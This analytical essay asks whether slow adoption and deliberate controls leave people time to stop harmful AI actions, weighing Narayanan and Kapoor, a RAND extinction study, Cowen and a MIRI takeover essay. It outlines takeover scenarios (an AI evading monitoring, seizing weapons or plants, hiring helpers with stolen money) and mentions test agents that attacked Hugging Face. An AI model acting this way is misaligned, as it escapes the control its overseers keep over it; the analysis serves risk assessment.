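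The essay is one of the main sources for the case for long response windows, along with a 2025 study of extinction risk by RAND, an American research organisation, and the economist Tyler Cowen's case for a slow AI take-off. None of the three sorts frictions into incidental ones and deliberate controls, so the labels below are an interpretation, and a few cases could fit either label.

### Slow adoption and slow action

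Slow adoption of AI gives people years to write rules, train staff and build defences, but T − d gets longer only if the harmful action itself proceeds slowly, giving people days or months to stop it. The evidence for slow adoption is much better than the evidence for slow action, and it's easy to mistake it for evidence of both.

Narayanan and Kapoor find limits on the speed of four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, a person's or firm's decision to adopt a product, and its diffusion through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. All four stages describe how AI comes into wider use, not how long one system takes to complete one task. Similarly, bad wiring could burn a factory down in an hour, even though factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors.

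Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. They write that deployment is not diffusion, because a company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once and find that hardly anyone uses it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. This is good evidence that habits change slowly. But it isn't reassuring about misuse, because 1% of a service with 500 million users is 5 million people, and somebody planning harm needs only their own access to the model.

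The guide also describes a friction that has disappeared. In the 1990s computers were expensive, modems were slow and there were few websites, so people got access to the internet gradually and learnt to use it as they did. New AI capabilities reach everybody on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss of this friction has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, since people still have to change how they work. But the price of a computer was an incidental friction for criminals too, and a criminal who already has a plan may not have to change much about how they work.

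The attack on Hugging Face did not require any customer to adopt anything, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test. This is a problem for the guide's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A defender of the guide could reply that a test with powerful tools and a weak sandbox is a kind of deployment. That seems reasonable, but then deployment can happen before any buyer, insurer or regulator has had a say, and the slow stages come too late to delay the harm.

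Slow adoption helps indirectly. As long as few power companies let AI systems run their equipment, a faulty system can damage only those few. Slow adoption also gives people time to install the alarms and gates that create a response window later, though they may not use it. A country that expects most firms to start using AI agents in ten years could introduce a rule in the second year requiring suppliers to confirm unusual orders. It could also do nothing and reach the tenth year with less friction than it had at the start.

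### Narayanan and Kapoor's frictions

Most of the frictions in the original essay fall clearly into one kind or the other.

| Friction | Kind | What it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|
| Changing habits and workflows | Incidental | Adoption |
| Redesigning factories and organisations | Incidental | Adoption |
| Tacit knowledge that nobody has written down | Incidental | Adoption, and some harmful projects |
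| Supervision of medical devices | Deliberate control | Adoption |
| The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Deliberate control | Adoption |
| Cautious road testing of self-driving cars | Deliberate control | Adoption |
| Privacy limits on sharing data | Deliberate control | Adoption |
| Drug trials and other experiments on people | Deliberate control and physical limit | Discovery and adoption |
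| Trading halts | Deliberate control | Harmful action |
| Financial controls | Deliberate control | Harmful action |
| Email filters and limits on access | Deliberate control | Harmful action |
| Screening at the procurement stage | Deliberate control | Harmful action |

Nearly all the incidental frictions slow adoption, and the frictions that would slow a harmful action are nearly all deliberate. Tacit knowledge is the main exception, and it seems to have held back the novices in the laboratory trial described earlier.

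Some entries combine both kinds of friction. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and insurers still prefer simple statistical models. The difficulty of finding such errors is incidental, because nobody wants testing to be hard, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing methods to improve. A hospital's refusal to rely on an untested tool is deliberate. Better auditing would shorten the delay, and hospitals could still refuse untested tools.

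Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that their economic case and their safety case rest on largely different arguments, and that a reader can consistently accept either without the other. The economic case is that more capable AI won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety case is that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. So a person who cites the slow spread of electricity as a reason to expect time to stop a dangerous AI system is combining two arguments that Narayanan and Kapoor treat separately.

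Their safety case consists almost entirely of deliberate controls. They recommend monitoring, which makes d earlier, and fail-safes, which make r very short by putting a malfunctioning system into a safe state by default. They would also limit the harm by giving each AI system access only to what it needs, and postpone T by designing its actions so that people can undo them. They are sceptical of having a human approve every decision, because they predict that in most settings the human will approve without scrutiny or the firm will lose to a less careful rival. Anthropic later found something close to this with its permission prompts.

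Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to sit outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, so an email filter is a better place to stop phishing. For the same reason, they would guard against biological weapons at the point where people buy and screen the materials. They add that restrictions on dangerous materials will also work against attackers who use AI. If so, their argument is only as strong as those restrictions, and in the MIT test 36 of 38 DNA providers shipped the disguised orders. This defence may therefore be weak at present, even if downstream is the right place for it.

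### RAND and the size of the task

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to.

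Much of the reassurance comes from physical scale. People are so numerous and widespread that the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a designed combination of pathogens could plausibly cause extinction if something also killed the communities that isolated themselves. Certain industrial gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but it would take a few hundred million tons of them.

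The other obstacles are people and their safeguards. An AI system would have to evade international monitoring, gain control of weapons or chemical plants, and persuade people to help it while hiding its purpose. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Monitoring and control over weapons are deliberate. The need for human maintainers is incidental, since nobody made data centres depend on technicians for safety, and their owners would gladly employ fewer. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found no plausible way for AI to overcome "existing constraints" and cause extinction through nuclear war. Some of those constraints are physical, but the limits on who can launch a weapon depend on governments keeping them in place.

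Physical scale determines how much work an attacker has to do, but it delays them only if they can't do the work in parallel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the task requires 300 megatons of gas and each plant makes one megaton a year. Thirty plants would take ten years, and 300 would take one. The time depends on how quickly the attacker can build or take over chemical plants, and the response window depends on how soon inspectors notice.

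The study also sets T very late, at the death of the last human. The scattered islands and polar stations give humanity a long time before that point, but no extra time to prevent the first billion deaths. Vermeer's question about extinction is legitimate, and he makes no claim about response windows, but estimating how long people would have to stop a catastrophe requires an earlier T.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI system doesn't have to kill a society's members before taking control, and cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of 9 million. Once people had lost control, the group argues, extinction could follow by any method and at any speed. A reader commented that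 this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of killing everyone.

The reply is a fair objection to the study's arithmetic, but the Observatory's point matters more for the friction argument, because T is the moment when people can no longer regain control, and killing eight billion people would come after it. The Rotterdam comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and made the bombing effective. An AI system would need an equivalent. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people. Payment controls, identity checks and the scruples of the people it tried to hire could all slow that plan, but the size of the human population would do little to slow it.

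### Cowen's slow sectors

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than without AI. He says this forecast does not depend on pessimism about the technology.

One of Cowen's reasons is that inefficient sectors tend to grow as a share of the economy. When machines make manufactured goods cheap, a larger share of spending goes to services that have not become more productive, many of which governments run or subsidise. He expects the organisations providing these services to adopt AI slowly, and tells doubters to sit in on a "Faculty Senate meeting", where university staff debate how to run their institution. This friction is mostly incidental. Some committees exist to prevent mistakes, but few people would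 argue that their meetings are long for safety reasons.

Drug approval is different because it includes a deliberate control, the requirement to show that a drug is safe and works. Cowen argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still limit how many reached patients. Part of the delay is a physical limit, because a side effect that takes two years to appear can't be found in a shorter trial. Any time a file spends waiting for a reviewer is incidental. Cowen evidently thinks approval could be faster, since he writes that it will be the constraint until the FDA "gets its act together".

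We can't infer much about harmful actions from either friction. Somebody making a poison doesn't apply for approval to sell it, and a slow university delays an attacker only if the attacker needs something from it. Cowen also notes that investors aren't pricing in a rapid transformation and that growth has stayed remarkably steady for centuries, but a three-week attack could happen in any year of steady growth.

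Another of Cowen's arguments carries over better. In economists' O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a team performs only as well as its worst member. Cowen expects humans to be the weak members of teams that include AI, so he thinks better AI will improve results only slowly. A harmful project that needs human help has the same problem, and may move only as fast as its slowest indispensable helper. But unlike the economy, which has to use nearly everybody, an attacker can look for quick helpers.

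### Removing each kind of friction

We can find out which kind of friction an argument depends on by imagining one kind removed and seeing how much time is left. In an invented example, an attacker spends 20 days on paperwork before a supplier's check raises an alarm and holds the order for 5 days. Delivery then takes 10 days because of poor coordination, and a cell culture needs another 20 days to grow. The harm becomes irreversible on day 55, so the alarm on day 20 leaves 35 days to respond.

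Without the incidental friction, the paperwork and delivery take no time. The alarm comes on day 0 and the harm on day 25, so people have 25 days to respond. With the paperwork and delivery but without the check, the harm comes on day 50, but nobody gets a warning. If people notice something odd only five days before the culture is ready, they have just those five days to respond.

| Version of the project | Time until harm | Response window |
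|---|---|---|
| All frictions | 55 days | 35 days |
| No incidental friction | 25 days | 25 days |
| No deliberate control | 50 days | 5 days |
| Neither | 20 days | 5 days |

Defenders lose 10 days if 30 days of incidental friction are removed, but they lose 30 days if a 5-day hold and its alarm are removed. This result depends on somebody taking the alarm seriously, which the people at OpenAI did not do in June 2026. If nobody does, the control adds only its five days of delay.

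The same tests work on the three published arguments, though only roughly, because none of them gives a duration for each friction.

| Argument | Without incidental friction | Without deliberate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption | Offices change quickly, but medicine and aviation stay slow | Medicine and aviation speed up, but organisations still need years to reorganise |
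| Narayanan and Kapoor on safety | Most of their defences remain | Few of their defences remain |
| RAND on extinction | Physical scale and monitoring remain, but AI may no longer need human maintainers | Physical scale still slows extinction, but people may notice too late |
| Cowen on growth | Drug approval and other rules remain | Slow sectors stay slow |

The arguments about adoption mostly hold even without deliberate controls. If every safety rule disappeared, a hospital would still have to retrain its staff and replace its old software. Adoption would probably still be gradual and take years, but a particular attack could take only a week.

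By contrast, the safety argument's claim that people will have time to stop a harmful action relies mainly on deliberate controls, even when the evidence offered for it is a history of incidental friction. Email filters and access limits would still work if slow offices and unwritten knowledge disappeared. But without those filters and limits, financial controls and procurement checks, an attacker would face only physical limits and whatever incidental friction remained in the economy.

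Both tests are extreme, and they treat the two kinds of friction as independent. In practice, losing one can weaken the other. If ordering gets easier, the extra orders could overwhelm a supplier's compliance officer, as machine-written stories overwhelmed *Clarkesworld*, and so weaken the control without anyone changing it.

### Could AI remove the frictions itself?

Skilled people can already remove many of the frictions these arguments rely on. A good consultant can connect two incompatible systems, and a good salesperson can win over a nervous manager, but such people are expensive and scarce. An AI system as capable as the best of them could do the same work in thousands of places at once, and it could learn an unfamiliar job by watching and asking questions, as a new employee does. Firms that didn't adopt it would lose business to firms that did. On this view, the slow spread of electricity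 is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because AI, unlike a dynamo, could redesign the workplace to make use of it.

The argument also applies to deliberate controls. AI developers could use capable systems to lobby against new rules and find ways around old ones. They could also break the rules and rely on satisfied customers to take their side, much as Uber did when it opened in cities whose taxi laws it ignored. People could still add friction deliberately, but they would have to do it before such systems arrived, or they would always be reacting.

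The guide answers that the bottlenecks are outside the AI system, so improving the system's design won't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. The obstacle is getting institutions to agree, and cleverer advice might not help with that. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, so the remaining slow steps tend to be slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

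This reply is strong for institutions that everyone has to share, such as air traffic control. It is weaker for an attacker, who doesn't need those institutions to modernise. A supplier can replace its own paper forms without anyone else's agreement, and it has a reason to because it wants faster sales. The objection is therefore convincing for incidental friction that a single firm can remove for profit. A deliberate control required by law is harder to remove, because somebody has to change the law or risk the penalty, and the control's supporters can also use capable AI.

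The objection also assumes that AI is at least as good as top human experts at nearly everything, including work in unfamiliar surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would make institutions move quickly. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### What if people hand over the keys?

In the friction argument, an AI system has to acquire money, equipment and permissions. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will supply all of these voluntarily. In 2016 Google used AI to cut the energy for cooling its servers by 40%. People come to expect results like that, and they connect the next system to more of their tools because it works even better. The most capable system at any time is also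 the most useful, so it will probably be running important parts of the economy before anybody considers it dangerous.

MIRI's essay illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that use equally good AI. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before it trades. The other follows the AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. According to the essay, careful firms in every industry will lose in this way.

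It adds that switching off a system gets harder as people come to depend on it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that the cut would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. A hospital that saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it can't easily go back to 100, even though that was acceptable before.

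In the inequality, T comes earlier when people willingly give the AI system access, because it doesn't have to spend time getting in. Dependence on the system makes r longer, because people argue before they act. Both changes reduce the margin without the system having to overcome any resistance.

The shutdown examples involve switching something off for a whole country, and many failures need a narrower response, such as the cut in network access that ended the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had restarted its tests soon after an earlier intrusion, which fits MIRI's account of people wanting a useful system back. A hospital can keep r short by practising for one day a month without its AI system, but the practice costs money and protects patients only if the hospital keeps it up.

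### Does poorly controlled AI fail commercially?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to play a large part in keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might take the order literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down. An AI system therefore has to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

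Narayanan and Kapoor agree with MIRI that a firm can't afford to have people check every decision, but they disagree with MIRI about whether anything cheaper can replace those people. The evidence from Claude Code favours Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since an automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did and took less time.

Whether careful firms outlast a careless one depends on how often the careless firm suffers large losses. Suppose MIRI's careless firm makes 1,000 trades a day at a profit of $10 each, and one trade in 100,000 loses $2 million. On average, it earns $1 million over 100 trading days and then loses $2 million, so its careful rivals need to survive for only a few months. If instead one trade in ten million loses $200 million, the average loss per trade is still $20, but the large loss comes on average after 10,000 trading days, or about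 forty years. The careful firms will probably have closed long before then.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence, and its owner gave up on it. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. That seems likely, but three companies are a small sample, and the pair left open how a fourth, Tesla, would fare.

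The case also shows how much the market relied on a deliberate control. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, yet they say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which a regulator had revoked. If the regulator had lacked that power, Cruise might have kept its cars on the road and remained competitive.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets are not enough everywhere. They write that clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made the firms bear the costs. Their modern example is social media. People can usually tell whose car crashed, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. An AI failure that spreads through many firms, or one that nobody can trace, would resemble social media more than a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor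 also accept that the eventual bankruptcy of a very large careless company is little consolation if the company brings down everyone else first.

So their answer to MIRI works best for frequent, visible harms that a court or regulator can trace to a firm. For rare disasters, it depends on legislators making firms pay in advance, for instance through inspections and licences. Such rules are deliberate controls, and legislators have to pass them before a disaster shows they are needed.

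### Relying on slow adoption while speeding it up

Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be time to adapt partly because diffusion is slow. They also want governments to ease the obstacles to diffusion, because the benefits of AI won't arrive automatically. They recommend training workers, publishing government data, improving the power grid and avoiding rules that freeze today's ways of doing business. In the guide, they announce further work on which barriers to reform. If these policies succeed, they will remove some of the delay that the forecast relies on.

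The authors reject the idea that regulation and diffusion have to conflict, and drones are a good example. Until 2016, firms in the United States didn't know which rules applied to small commercial drones. The Federal Aviation Administration then set clear requirements, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. The uncertainty was an incidental friction that delayed careful and careless operators alike. The new rules let operators start sooner and gave the authorities more control, through a register of drones and a test for pilots.

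Governments could resolve much of the tension by removing incidental frictions and keeping or adding deliberate controls. But before they remove an incidental friction, they need to replace any protection it provides, such as the bookkeeper's ability to spot changed bank details. The same applies to any protection that came from signing on paper in front of somebody. The ESIGN Act, an American law of 2000, made electronic signatures legally valid, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with building trust in online business.

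Their proposals don't follow this line exactly, because they would also relax some deliberate controls. One example is rules that treat everything in insurance or hiring as high-risk, even though the same office may use AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms. They cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who says that government agencies have a "procedure fetish". Relaxing some deliberate controls is reasonable in principle, since a deliberate rule can still protect nobody. But somebody has to judge each control on its merits, and a firm that wants to drop an expensive but useful one will also call it bureaucracy.

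Easier adoption shortens the response window unless defenders also get faster. Narayanan and Kapoor propose early-warning systems, mandatory reports of AI failures and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. Those measures would have to take effect at least as fast as commercial changes, but a company can buy a faster ordering system this month, while a public health agency may have to wait for next year's budget.
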